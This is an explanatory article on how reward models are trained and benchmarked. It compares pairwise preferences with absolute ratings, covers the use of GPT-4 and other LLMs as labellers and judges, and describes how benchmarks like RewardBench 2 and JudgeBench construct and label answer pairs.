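# Reward-model benchmarks built on pairwise preferences and absolute ratings, and the use of GPT-4 labels in place of human judgements

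## What a reward model does and what its benchmarks contain

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores an answer to a prompt, as an estimate of how good people would find the answer. Developers of chat assistants need this estimate because nobody can write a formula for a helpful reply, and because a training run produces far more answers than people could read. A reward-model benchmark is a fixed set of labelled answers used to measure how well a reward model's scores match the labels. Each label is either a choice between two answers or a rating of one. Some labels come from people and others from a language model, commonly one in OpenAI's GPT-4 family.

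### Training on pairs of answers

Reward models are usually trained on pairwise preferences. A labeller reads a prompt with two answers and picks the better one, which becomes the chosen answer; the other becomes the rejected answer. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used this method for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and asked them to rank between four and nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, so a labeller can produce many comparisons from one round of reading. The reward model was a language model of six billion parameters with a new final layer that outputs a single number.

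To get from choices to scores, developers use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. If the reward model gives answer A the score $r_A$ and answer B the score $r_B$, the probability that a labeller prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Scores of 2.0 and 1.0 therefore imply a 73% chance that a labeller prefers the first answer. Training adjusts the model until it gives high probability to the choices that labellers really made, by minimising this loss over all pairs:

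$$\text{loss} = -\log P(\text{chosen} \succ \text{rejected})$$

If the labeller preferred the answer scored 2.0, the loss on that pair is about 0.31. If the labeller preferred the other answer, the loss is about 1.31, and the next update raises the score that was too low and lowers the one that was too high. Pairs that the model already orders correctly by a wide margin add almost nothing to the loss.

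The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so scores of 102 and 101 also give 73%. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* that adding any quantity that depends only on the prompt leaves every predicted preference unchanged. A score of 2.0 therefore has no fixed meaning, and a poem that scores 2.0 is not necessarily a better answer than a reply to a tax question that scores 1.0. This doesn't matter when a benchmark compares two answers to the same prompt, but it complicates comparison with a label such as 4 on a scale of 1 to 5, because the training described above doesn't tie the scores to such a scale.

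The formula also treats disagreement between labellers as noise around a single underlying quality. Such disagreement is common; Ouyang and colleagues' labellers agreed with each other on about 73% of comparisons. If 73 labellers in 100 prefer A to B, a score gap of 1.0 fits their choices. But if half strongly prefer A and half strongly prefer B, the best-fitting gap is zero, the same as if nobody had a preference.

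### Selecting answers and training a policy

Best-of-N is the simplest use of a reward model. A language model writes N answers to the same prompt, the reward model scores each one, and the system returns the answer with the highest score. This requires no change to the language model, but it has to generate N answers instead of one. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) used 1,024 answers per prompt by default, and *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) used 16. Because only the top-scoring answer is returned, the system can return a bad answer if the reward model overrates just that one.

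Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, goes further and changes the language model, which in this setting goes by the name of the policy. The policy writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and a learning algorithm adjusts the policy's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The cycle then repeats over many thousands of prompts. Rafailov and colleagues write the goal as

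$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $x$ is a prompt, $y$ an answer from the policy $\pi$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage. The KL term measures how far the policy has moved from that copy, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. Without the penalty the policy could drift towards strange answers on which the reward model's scores are no longer accurate.

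The gains can be large. Ouyang and colleagues' labellers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. RLHF is now only one part of the training that follows pretraining. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) covers it alongside a newer method that takes its rewards from automatic checks in fields such as mathematics. Reward models matter most for tasks that have no such check.

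### Scalar models, LLM judges and implicit rewards

The model described so far outputs a single number and is called a scalar reward model. Benchmarks usually test two other kinds of scorer alongside it.

An LLM judge is a general language model prompted to compare or rate answers. It needs no training for the job. Lambert reprints a well-known prompt from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), the paper that established the approach. The judge is told to consider qualities such as accuracy, depth and level of detail, to ignore the order and length of the two answers, and to give a short explanation and a verdict of A, B or a tie. A pairwise judge compares the two answers directly, whereas a scalar model, as *JudgeBench* (2024) notes, scores each answer on its own. A judge can also rate single answers. Malik and colleagues tried this with a scale of 1 to 10 and found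 the ratings coarse, because judges tended to give several of the four answers to a prompt the same number.

Some developers train a language model to write out a judgement before it gives a preference, and call the result a generative reward model. The terminology is not settled. Lambert treats "generative reward modeling" and "LLM-as-a-judge" as one topic, while *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) separates them by whether the model had any training for the task. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) calls scalar models "discriminative".

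*Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a trade-off between the approaches. Scalar models are efficient and yield probabilities, but they rely on superficial cues that fail on complex or unfamiliar tasks. Written reasoning works better on hard tasks, but a score expressed in words is less flexible than a number. Lee and colleagues propose a hybrid, so they have some reason to stress the faults of both. Benchmark results do not show judges ahead overall. In the tables of *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024), which leave out commercial models, the best scalar model scored 89.0 and the best open-weight judge 75.4. A year later, on the harder RewardBench 2, the best scalar model scored 84.1, the best judge 82.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, also used as a judge, 79.5.

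The remaining kind of scorer is a by-product. Direct preference optimization, or DPO, is a method that trains the policy on chosen and rejected answers without building a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues showed that the resulting policy nonetheless contains one, which anyone can read off from its probabilities:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

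The term $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one compares two answers. The comparison then depends only on the factor by which training changed each answer's probability. If training doubled the probability of answer A and halved that of answer B, A has the higher implicit reward, even if the policy is still more likely to write B. The calculation requires the reference model as well as the trained one, and developers do not always release both.

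DPO models were attractive to test because they are plentiful, but the accuracy of their implicit rewards varied across test sets. The best DPO model from the Tülu 2 family, with 70 billion parameters, scored 97.5% on RewardBench's easier chat pairs. On older human-preference test sets it averaged 52.8%, barely better than guessing, while the leading scalar models reached about 75%.

### What a benchmark item looks like

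Both items in this table are invented.

| | Pairwise item | Rated item |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | A train leaves at 9:40 and arrives at 11:15. How long is the journey? | Explain to a ten-year-old why the sky is blue. |
| Answer or answers | A: "It is one hour to 10:40 and 35 minutes more to 11:15, so 1 hour 35 minutes." B: "11.15 minus 9.40 is 1.75, so 1 hour 45 minutes." | "Sunlight is a mix of colours. Air scatters blue light more than red, so blue reaches you from all over the sky." |
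| Label | A is better | 4 out of 5 for helpfulness |

The label on the train question could have come from a person who read both answers, from GPT-4 comparing them, or from a short program that checked each final figure against 1 hour 35 minutes. The benchmark's builders could also have known the label from the start, if they produced answer B by asking a model to insert a mistake. No program can check the rating of the sky answer, so it has to come from a person, from several people whose ratings the builders average, or from an LLM judge. Reasonable raters could differ by a point over whether a ten-year-old knows the word "scatters". Ouyang and colleagues collected human ratings of this sort, on a scale of 1 to 7, to evaluate finished models.

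The reference label is the label that the benchmark treats as correct, whatever its source. A reward model's pairwise accuracy is the share of pairwise items on which it scores the chosen answer above the rejected one. Random guessing gives 50%. Pairwise accuracy directly measures agreement with the reference labels, so it measures the ability to recognise good answers only to the extent that those labels are right.

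Before 2024, developers had no benchmark designed for reward models. They used held-out test sets from older preference datasets, where, according to Lambert and colleagues, disagreement between annotators limited accuracy to 60 to 70%. Several newer training datasets had no test set. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released RewardBench on 20 March 2024, and Ai2's announcement of *RewardBench* (2024) called it the first benchmark and leaderboard for reward models. It launched with results for more than 30 models, and the paper reported results for more than 80. RewardBench tests scalar models, LLM judges and DPO models on the same pairs.

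### The three roles of GPT-4

By then GPT-4 had already taken over much of the labelling in open research because it was cheaper than human labelling and could produce more labels. Dubois and colleagues calculated in 2023 that labelling 1,000 outputs with commercial language models cost 6 dollars, about a fiftieth of the cost of crowdworkers. Quality seemed to suffer little. A single GPT-4 prompt agreed with their human annotators 65% of the time, close to the 66% agreement between the annotators themselves. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* reported that strong LLM judges agreed with human experts over 80% of the time, about as often as the experts agreed with each other. The lower cost let university groups build datasets they could not have afforded before, and *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) gathered more than a million pieces of GPT-4 feedback.

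GPT-4 can be used at three stages of a reward model's lifecycle, and a claim about "GPT-4 labels" is hard to assess without knowing which stage it refers to.

- It can label training data. The reward model then learns to predict GPT-4's choices, and people's choices only where the two coincide. One of the training mixtures that Malik and colleagues used, from the Tülu 3 project, consists of 270,000 pairs with GPT-4o's preferences.
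- It can label the benchmark, so that its verdicts become the reference labels. For the factuality questions in RewardBench 2, GPT-4o sorted answers into accurate and inaccurate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from Anthropic, then picked the most accurate of each set of four, and the builders threw out the roughly 30% of items on which the two models disagreed.
- It can take the test, as an LLM judge whose accuracy appears in the table beside everyone else's. JudgeBench tested GPT-4o this way in 2024. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* still did so in November 2026, with a version from August 2024.

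Malik and colleagues trained reward models on the Tülu mixture, which GPT-4o had labelled, and tested them on factuality items that GPT-4o had also helped to label. Starting from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the model trained on Tülu scored 75.4% on factuality, against 62.5% for one trained on Skywork, a rival mixture of 80,000 preferences from existing datasets. On RewardBench 2's test of whether answers stay on topic, the Skywork model scored higher, with 92.3% against 76.2%. The shared labeller may explain part of Tülu's advantage on factuality, although the check by Claude should have removed some of GPT-4o's peculiar verdicts. The size of the Tülu mixture or its prompts may also explain part of it. The experiment varied the labeller, size and prompts together, so it cannot separate their effects.

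## Choosing between pairwise preferences and absolute ratings

Benchmark builders must choose whether to ask labellers, human or GPT-4, which of two answers is better or how good each answer is on a scale such as 1 to 5. When researchers collect both kinds of label for the same answers, the labels often conflict, and the choice of question affects which reward models score well.

### What a comparison leaves out

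A pairwise preference shows which of two answers is better, but not by how much or whether either is good. One prompt may have a correct answer and a dangerous one, another may have two correct answers that differ by a clumsy sentence, and a third may have two useless answers, one slightly less so than the other. All three pairs get the same label. Misordering the first pair is a much worse mistake than misordering the second, but pairwise accuracy counts them equally.

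*Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) applies this to LLM judges that rank texts. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, reversing the label on a pair changes the log-probability of the data by exactly the gap between the two underlying scores, so reversing a near-tie barely changes it. Brocai and Becker simulated judges that all matched human choices on 60% of pairs and differed only in which pairs they got wrong. The judges that erred on widely separated pairs recovered the human ranking far less well. They then tested six small judges, including GPT-5.4 mini and nano, on school texts and student essays, and measured how often each judge kept its verdict when the two texts swapped places. This consistency correlated with ranking accuracy at 0.90 on the most widely separated pairs, but at only 0.25 on the closest. They had only 12 data points, but a benchmark that stores only "A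 is better" can't distinguish close pairs from widely separated ones at all.

Comparisons can also contradict one another. A labeller may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which is called a cycle or a failure of transitivity. A scalar reward model cannot reproduce a cycle, because if it scores A above B and B above C, it must score A above C. It will therefore disagree with the labeller on at least one of the three pairs.

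*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) measured how often LLM judges' preferences break transitivity on AlpacaEval, a set of instructions for testing chat models. GPT-4-Turbo compared the answers of three models at a time, in both orders. Its preferences broke transitivity on 4.0% of instructions when the models differed clearly in strength, and on 8.5% when all three were close. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, the rate was 21 to 23% however close the models were. The violations disappeared when Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's preferences over all the instructions to compare whole models. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) notes that human preferences can also be non-transitive.

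Many of the transitivity violations reported in this literature involve ties rather than strict cycles. In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4o broke transitivity in 11.7% of sets of four answers, but they count violations involving ties, and these make up most of the total. In such a case, the judge calls A equal to B and B equal to C, then prefers A to C. Brocai and Becker found no strict cycles in their six judges, and they argue that the pattern with ties can be reasonable. If three essays each improve slightly on the last, a judge may see no clear difference between neighbouring essays but still prefer the third to the first.

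Cycles are therefore a small problem for a benchmark. Even if all of GPT-4-Turbo's violations, at the 8.5% rate, were full cycles, a scalar model would lose less than three points of accuracy on pairs from the trios tested. It matters more that pairwise preferences omit the size of the difference between responses, since this affects every pair.

### What a rating leaves out

Absolute ratings can't form cycles, because numbers can always be put in order. They also show how good each answer is, so a 2 and a 1 indicate that both answers are poor. But a rating depends on how the rater uses the scale. In *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023), crowdworkers and GPT-3.5-Turbo rated the same answers from 1 to 7. The crowdworkers gave a large share of the answers a 7, while GPT-3.5-Turbo did so less than 5% of the time and mostly chose 5 or 6. If one person rates answer A and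 another rates answer B, the difference between the ratings may therefore reflect only how the two raters use the scale.

Ratings also produce ties, especially from LLM judges, which tend to bunch their scores near the top of the scale. Even a fine scale can leave many ties. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), GPT-5 rated answers from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 distinct values, and its ratings tied on 59.8% of 7,000 pairs of answers. When it compared the two answers directly, with a tie allowed, it called a tie on 3.9%.

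GPT-5 could often tell apart answers to which it had given the same rating. Landesberg had a reference score for each answer, though this was only a proxy for quality. On the 3,662 pairs where GPT-5's ratings tied but the reference scores differed, its direct comparisons picked the better-scoring answer 78.5% of the time. But comparing did worse than rating in a stricter test with four answers per prompt, in which GPT-5 compared every answer with every other under a fixed accounting of compute.

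### Turning ratings into pairs

Developers often have ratings but want to train or test on pairs. They usually convert the ratings by marking the higher-rated answer in each pair as the chosen one. If the ratings are equal, the pair has no preference, and developers drop it because the pairwise training loss can't use it.

Suppose a prompt has four answers rated 6, 5, 5 and 2. They form six pairs, but converting the ratings to pairwise preferences leaves only five, because the two answers rated 5 are tied. The converted data shows that the answer rated 6 was preferred to the others, but not by how much. It also doesn't show whether the best answer was rated 6 or 3.

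The number of dropped pairs can be large. In the data of Bansal and colleagues, 57.4% of pairs tied after conversion when GPT-3.5-Turbo did the rating, and 40.8% when people did. To avoid discarding more than half of their data, they trained one reward model on the ratings themselves. They rescaled each rating to a value $a'$ between 0 and 1 and minimised

$$\text{loss} = \big(\sigma(f(x,y)) - a'\big)^2$$

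where $f(x,y)$ is the model's score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\sigma$ squeezes that score into the range from 0 to 1. Unlike the Bradley–Terry loss, this ties the score to a fixed scale, so a high score means a high rating on any prompt.

Converting ratings to pairwise preferences can preserve part of the distance between them. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, subtracted one rating from the other and capped the difference at two points in either direction, which keeps "a little better" distinct from "much better". Converting pairwise preferences to ratings is harder. A Bradley–Terry fit turns many comparisons into scores, but the scores have no fixed zero, so someone still has to supply a few actual ratings to set where "good" begins.

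### How often the two formats conflict

Bansal and colleagues are the usual source for the claim that the format changes the label. They generated five answers per prompt with Alpaca-7B, a small model from early 2023, and collected both ratings and direct comparisons. After converting the ratings into pairs, they checked whether the two labels matched on 500 pairs for people and 42,000 for GPT-3.5-Turbo. The labels conflicted on 59.4% of the human pairs and 58% of the GPT-3.5-Turbo pairs. (The paper's introduction prints these two figures the other way round, but its tables settle the matter.)

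"Conflict" here covers two quite different events, and adding up the cells of their tables separates them:

| Result for a pair | People | GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Both formats favour the same answer | 27.3% | 14.3% |
| Both formats give "equal" | 13.3% | 27.7% |
| Only one format gives "equal" | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| The formats favour opposite answers | 14.2% | 8.9% |

Most of the headline disagreement thus comes from pairs on which one format showed a difference and the other did not, and outright reversals are far rarer. Even so, agreement between the formats is weak. When both formats favoured an answer, they favoured opposite answers 34% of the time for people and 38% for GPT-3.5-Turbo, compared with 50% for coin flips. On these tables, Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance, is only about 0.11 for people and 0.06 for GPT-3.5-Turbo.

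The meaning of "equal" also differs between the columns. Crowdworkers could choose "equal" but were told to do so sparingly. GPT-3.5-Turbo did not have that option. Bansal and colleagues had it compare each pair of answers twice, once in each order, and recorded "equal" if its choice changed. Its 47% of "equal" comparisons therefore reflect sensitivity to order as much as any judgement that the answers were equally good.

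The conflict was probably higher because all the answers came from one model, so many pairs were close in quality. Using thirteen crowdworkers for the rating and a different thirteen for the comparing also probably raised it, since differences between people were mixed with the effect of the format. Dsouza and Kovatchev removed the differences between people by having the same 33 graduate students label the same answers in both formats at different times. A student's two labels matched on 60% of pairs. Most of the mismatches were due to ties, but on about 12% of pairs the two labels favored opposite answers.

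Better judges conflict with themselves less, but they still do so often. GPT-4 had a conflict rate of 50% in a small check by Bansal and colleagues. Wang and colleagues found a rate of 28% for GPT-4o, counting ties, on answers from a range of models, balanced across rating levels. They then replaced the five-point scale with a 100-point one and averaged the possible ratings, weighting each by the probability GPT-4o gave it. This lowered the rate only to about 23%, so the coarse scale accounts for a modest part of the conflict.

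Another part of the disagreement seems to come from what labellers attend to. One of Bansal and colleagues' prompts asked for a fill-in-the-blank question around the word "peeling", with strict rules on length and names that neither answer followed. The raters checked each answer against the prompt and gave the first a 4 for partial compliance and the second a 2. Two of the three people who compared the answers preferred the second, one of them because the first was "kind of boring in comparison". Bansal and colleagues also had labellers rate two answers side by side. Those ratings conflicted with the separate ratings on 58% of 500 pairs, so seeing a second answer appears to affect how labellers rate the first.

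The feedback format also affects the reward models trained on it. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and another on its comparisons, and used each to pick the best of 64 answers. They then measured how often the chosen answers beat an older OpenAI model's answers. When people compared the answers, the comparison-trained model improved the win rate by 11.2 points over no selection, and the rating-trained model by 5.3. When people rated the answers, the improvements were 4.3 and 5.0 points. This reversal is tiny, but it was larger with GPT-3.5-Turbo as evaluator and a different reward model, and it persisted when both reward models were trained with the same pairwise loss. A benchmark of pairs may therefore favour reward models trained on comparisons for reasons unrelated to their quality.

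### Irrelevant features and the robustness of ratings

In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested how easily an LLM judge is misled under each format, which helps in deciding which to trust when they conflict. They took pairs of answers from MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn questions, and recorded which answer the judge favoured. Then they had an OpenAI model rewrite the losing answer to sound more assertive, long-winded or flattering, without changing its facts, and asked the judge again. The judge switched to the rewritten answer in about 35% of cases when comparing the two answers and about 9% when rating each one.

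Another test used pairs of equal quality. Each prompt contained three formatting instructions that a program could check, such as the number of paragraphs, and both answers obeyed all of them. The judge had to assess only whether the answers followed the format, so a tie was the right verdict. The judge gave both answers the same rating in 85 to 93% of the pairs, but when comparing them directly it declared a tie in only 2 to 7%, although the prompt offered that option. In the direct comparisons, it tended to favour the answer with the irrelevant feature.

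The judges were open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, two from Meta's Llama 3 family and two from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. Tripathi and colleagues left out GPT models because they had written or edited the test answers, they had a strong position bias, and the method needed access to the judge's internal probabilities. The 35% and 9% figures therefore don't estimate how GPT-4's labels behave.

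Coarse scores could explain some of the advantage of ratings. If an assertive tone adds a fifth of a point to the judge's assessment, a score in whole points will usually not change. Tripathi and colleagues averaged the numbers 1 to 7, weighted by the probability that the judge gave to each, which should have given finer scores. But scores were identical on nine pairs out of ten, so the ratings were coarse in practice, either because someone rounded them or because the judges put nearly all their probability on one number.

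Another experiment in the same paper partly tests this. Tripathi and colleagues compared an answer that followed all three instructions with one that broke one, two or three of them. Ratings too coarse to register anything would have been the same for both answers. The two large judges rated the better answer higher, even after the worse one became more assertive, so coarseness can't be the whole explanation. Their pairwise comparisons became much less accurate under the same change when the worse answer broke only one or two instructions.

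Absolute ratings probably ignore changes in tone partly because they are coarse, which also makes them miss small real improvements. The experiment doesn't cover slight differences in quality, since a broken instruction is a plain fault that the prompt told the judge to look for. On slight differences, the evidence from Landesberg favours pairwise comparison, because GPT-5 gave the same rating to many answers that it could separate by comparing them.

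### Whether people agree more when they compare

The traditional argument for comparisons is that people find them easier and therefore agree more. *Who can we trust?* (2026) reports that earlier research on LLM judges found comparisons more stable and closer to human judgements than absolute scores. Two recent studies had the same people use both formats on the same material, and their results differ.

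Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, asked 15 experts to judge 150 Chinese paintings on five qualities such as brush technique and composition. Agreement among the experts, measured by Kendall's W (0 for no agreement, 1 for identical rankings), was 0.795 for rankings built from comparisons and 0.697 for those built from ratings. Comparisons produced higher agreement in 14 of 15 combinations of painting type and quality, with the largest gains on the more subjective qualities.

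Part of that result could be due to the larger number of comparisons. For each quality, an expert rated a painting once but compared it with about 24 others, and averaging over more judgements reduces noise. Zhao and colleagues report that the advantage remained when they equalised the number of judgements. However, the result concerns whole rankings of paintings based on experts' judgements, so it may not apply to a crowdworker's single comparison of two chatbot answers.

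Dsouza and Kovatchev studied something closer to that situation and found no clear advantage for comparisons. Their students labelled 720 pairs of chatbot answers from an Anthropic dataset, with two students per pair. The two students' preferences matched 59% of the time when they compared answers directly and 54% of the time when Dsouza and Kovatchev derived the preferences from ratings. After correction for chance, agreement was 0.40 for comparisons and 0.38 for ratings. On the finer labels, which include the size of the difference or the rating itself, agreement was slightly higher for ratings (0.48) than for comparisons (0.43). Students also contradicted each other outright on more pairs when comparing (19%) than when rating (14%).

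The instructions may account for some of the difference between the studies. Zhao and colleagues' experts used named criteria from an established tradition, whereas Dsouza and Kovatchev deliberately left "quality" undefined. In Dsouza and Kovatchev's data, the pairs on which students disagreed strongly overlapped by only about 25% between the two formats. Deleting contested items from a benchmark may therefore remove some that would look clear in the other format.

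### Which format suits which purpose

Pairwise comparisons work well for choosing among answers to the same prompt, as Best-of-N does. Ratings are weaker there because much of their variation comes from differences between prompts. In Landesberg's main test, 74% of the variation in GPT-5's ratings was between prompts rather than between answers to the same prompt. The ratings' correlation with the reference scores was 0.47 overall but 0.27 within prompts. Picking the top-rated of four answers gave only 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect choice would have given.

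Ratings are the better choice when absolute quality matters. A pairwise label doesn't show whether an answer is good enough to show a user, or whether all the answers to a prompt are bad. Ratings also suit requirements that can be stated in advance, such as following a format. Tripathi and colleagues recommend them for such requirements because a confident tone is less likely to sway a rating than a comparison. When two fluent answers both meet the requirements, their ratings will often tie, and only a comparison is likely to give the benchmark a usable label.

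Ratings cost less to collect than pairwise preferences. Four answers need four ratings but six comparisons, or twelve if the labeller sees each pair in both orders, and the gap widens with each added answer. Bansal and colleagues paid 150 dollars for 24,600 ratings from GPT-3.5-Turbo and 600 dollars for 46,500 comparisons in both orders, roughly twice as much per label.

Builders can also collect both. The simplest way is to ask for a preference and its strength, as Dsouza and Kovatchev did with their options of "a little better" and "much better". Zhao and colleagues used comparisons to rank the paintings, then fixed the scale with a few paintings whose ratings the experts agreed on. As a check, they calculated the final scores with two statistical methods. The two sets of scores differed by an average of 0.16 points on the scale of 1 to 5 with the rated paintings as anchors, and by 0.28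 without them.

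## Building a benchmark of answer pairs

Building a pairwise benchmark takes four steps: find prompts, generate answers, decide which answer to each prompt is better, and filter out unreliable items. Benchmarks differ most in the third step. The label can come from a program that checks the answer, a known correct solution, an error the builders inserted, a human vote or an LLM judge.

RewardBench 2 relies on all of these except human votes, so it is a good example to follow through the four steps. Malik and colleagues built 1,865 items in six domains: Factuality (475 items), Precise Instruction Following (160), Math (183), Safety (450), Focus (495) and Ties (102). Focus tests whether an answer stays on topic, and Ties contains questions with several correct answers. Outside Ties, each item has one correct answer and three wrong ones, and a reward model passes only if it scores the correct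 answer highest. Guessing therefore gives 25% instead of the usual 50%, which leaves more room between chance and the best models.

### Finding prompts

Prompts are easiest to get from existing tests, and they often come with a solution or a set of answers, which saves work later. For RewardBench, Lambert and colleagues took chat prompts from AlpacaEval and MT-Bench, programming problems from HumanEvalPack, mathematics problems from the MATH dataset, and many of the safety prompts from XSTest, which mixes harmful requests with harmless ones that sound alarming. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) used mostly the same sources.

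The drawback is that developers use the same tests to evaluate finished chat models, so a benchmark score may appear to predict a chat model's performance partly because the benchmark and those evaluations share prompts. To avoid this, Malik and colleagues took about 70% of their prompts from previously unpublished messages that people had typed to a chatbot. The messages come from WildChat, which collects conversations with users' consent. Malik and colleagues sorted them by quality and topic, using automatic classifiers and manual review, and checked that none overlapped with twenty widely used tests. They selected the final set from about 3,000 good prompts. The advantage of unseen prompts fades after publication, because later models may train on them.

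Four of the six domains use the unseen prompts. The Safety prompts are based on CoCoNot, an existing collection of requests that a model should not simply carry out. Malik and colleagues wrote the Ties questions with some help from AI models.

*RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) also used WildChat, but mainly conversations that were already public. It sorted English prompts into 49 scenarios, 37 for helpfulness and 12 for harmlessness, because what makes a good answer depends on the situation. For example, conciseness matters more in a summary than in a story. A request for help with a violent crime calls for a firm refusal, while a message about self-harm also calls for care.

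*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents a benchmark called Preference Proxy Evaluations. Part of it comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors type a question, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for one. The prompts in this part are in more than 121 languages, and a little over half are in English.

### Generating answers

A simple way to get a good answer and a bad one is to ask a strong model and a weak model. In 100 of RewardBench's pairs, GPT-4 Turbo wrote the chosen answer and Alpaca 7B the rejected one. But such answers also differ in length, layout and tone, so a reward model can choose correctly by recognising the strong model's style. For another 95 pairs, Lambert and colleagues reduced the difference in length by picking two models whose answers averaged 1,790 and 1,774 characters. In RewardBench's mathematics pairs,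 the chosen answer is a reference solution and the rejected one comes from a version of GPT-4, so writing style could also reveal the label.

*JudgeBench* avoids the problem by having GPT-4o write both answers in every pair. This also makes the pairs hard to judge, because a model that answers a question correctly on some attempts and incorrectly on others will probably struggle to tell its own correct and incorrect answers apart. However, the pairs may be harder for GPT-4o than for other judges, since they come from questions on which GPT-4o was unreliable.

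For RM-Bench, Liu and colleagues also had GPT-4o write most of the answers, but they deliberately varied the style. In one example, the correct answer describes Schrödinger's cat as an illustration of quantum superposition, and the wrong one replaces "superposition" with "entanglement". The reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B scored them almost equally, at 4.48 and 4.47. Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong answer raised its score to 4.66.

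Each RM-Bench prompt has a correct and an incorrect answer, each written in three styles: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with headings and lists. Comparing every correct version with every incorrect one gives nine comparisons per prompt. The hardest comparisons are between a short correct answer and a detailed incorrect one with headings and lists.

GPT-4o produced the styles by writing the formatted version first, then removing the formatting, and then summarising the result. For this to work, the summary must still contain the error. The short versions of the chat answers average 40 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), about a tenth of the length of the formatted ones, so an error in a minor detail could be lost.

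Malik and colleagues instead collected answers from 20 models in most domains. They had found that reward models slightly favour answers from the language model they were built on, so a benchmark with answers from a single model could raise some reward models' scores and lower others'.

### Labels from programs and known solutions

Short programs label the answers in RewardBench 2's Precise Instruction Following items. Malik and colleagues added a constraint to a user's prompt, such as avoiding the letter "u" or ending every sentence with an emoji. A program then checked whether each answer obeyed the constraint, and they combined one answer that did with three that did not.

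Such a program does not assess the rest of the answer. If the rule is to avoid the letter "u", a useless reply without that letter passes, and nobody can say in general whether it is better than a helpful reply that breaks the rule. Malik and colleagues therefore took all four answers to a prompt from the same model, so that they would be similar in general quality. They also dropped constraints that ruin almost any answer, such as starting each word with the next letter of the alphabet, and read every item to check that obeying the rule had not spoiled the correct answer.

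When a question has a known solution, a program can check each answer against it. *JudgeBench* contains 350 pairs of answers checked this way: 154 on general knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on mathematics and 42 on coding. The questions come from university-level exams, logic puzzles, and mathematics and programming contests. GPT-4o answered each question several times, and *JudgeBench* keeps only the questions with at least one right and one wrong answer. The checking programs sometimes rejected a correct answer because of its format, which would have produced pairs with two correct answers. GPT-4o-mini therefore graded the answers again regardless of format, and *JudgeBench* excludes any answer on which the two grades differed.

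Frick and colleagues applied the same principle on a larger scale. They took prompts from five established tests of general knowledge, mathematics, graduate-level science, programming and instruction following, and had one of four models answer each prompt 32 times. This gave them 2,555 usable prompts and 81,760 answers. With 32 answers per prompt, they can measure how well a reward model does at Best-of-N as N grows, which is impossible with a single pair.

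They also dropped most prompts on which fewer than 10% or more than 90% of the answers were correct. With 32 answers per prompt, a prompt normally needed between 4 and 28 correct ones to stay in. The lower limit partly guards against lucky guesses, since a model can pick the right multiple-choice option after nonsensical reasoning. Because the labels are based on the final result, an answer that reaches a correct conclusion through a bad argument still counts as good, although an expert might disagree.

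RewardBench 2's mathematics questions came from users, so they had no official solutions. Malik and colleagues sampled five answers from each of eight models and took the most common result as correct. They then used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open model, to compare each answer with that result, because a simple text comparison fails when answers differ in rounding or units. Either step can go wrong, for instance if most models make the same mistake, so Malik and colleagues read every item. One question asks what kind of triangle has angles of 27°, 73° and 80°. All three wrong answers call it obtuse, and one says that 80° is greater than 90°.

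The Ties questions don't need any of this, because they were written with known correct answers. For example, "Name a color of the rainbow" has seven correct answers. A good reward model should score all seven above any wrong answer without strongly favouring any one of them. An ordinary chosen-and-rejected pair cannot test this, because it has only one correct answer.

### Labels from inserted errors

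In almost a third of RewardBench's pairs, the rejected answer is a correct one with an error inserted. HumanEvalPack supplies 164 programming problems in each of six languages, each with a working solution and a buggy copy, for a total of 984 pairs. The two versions often differ by only one or two tokens.

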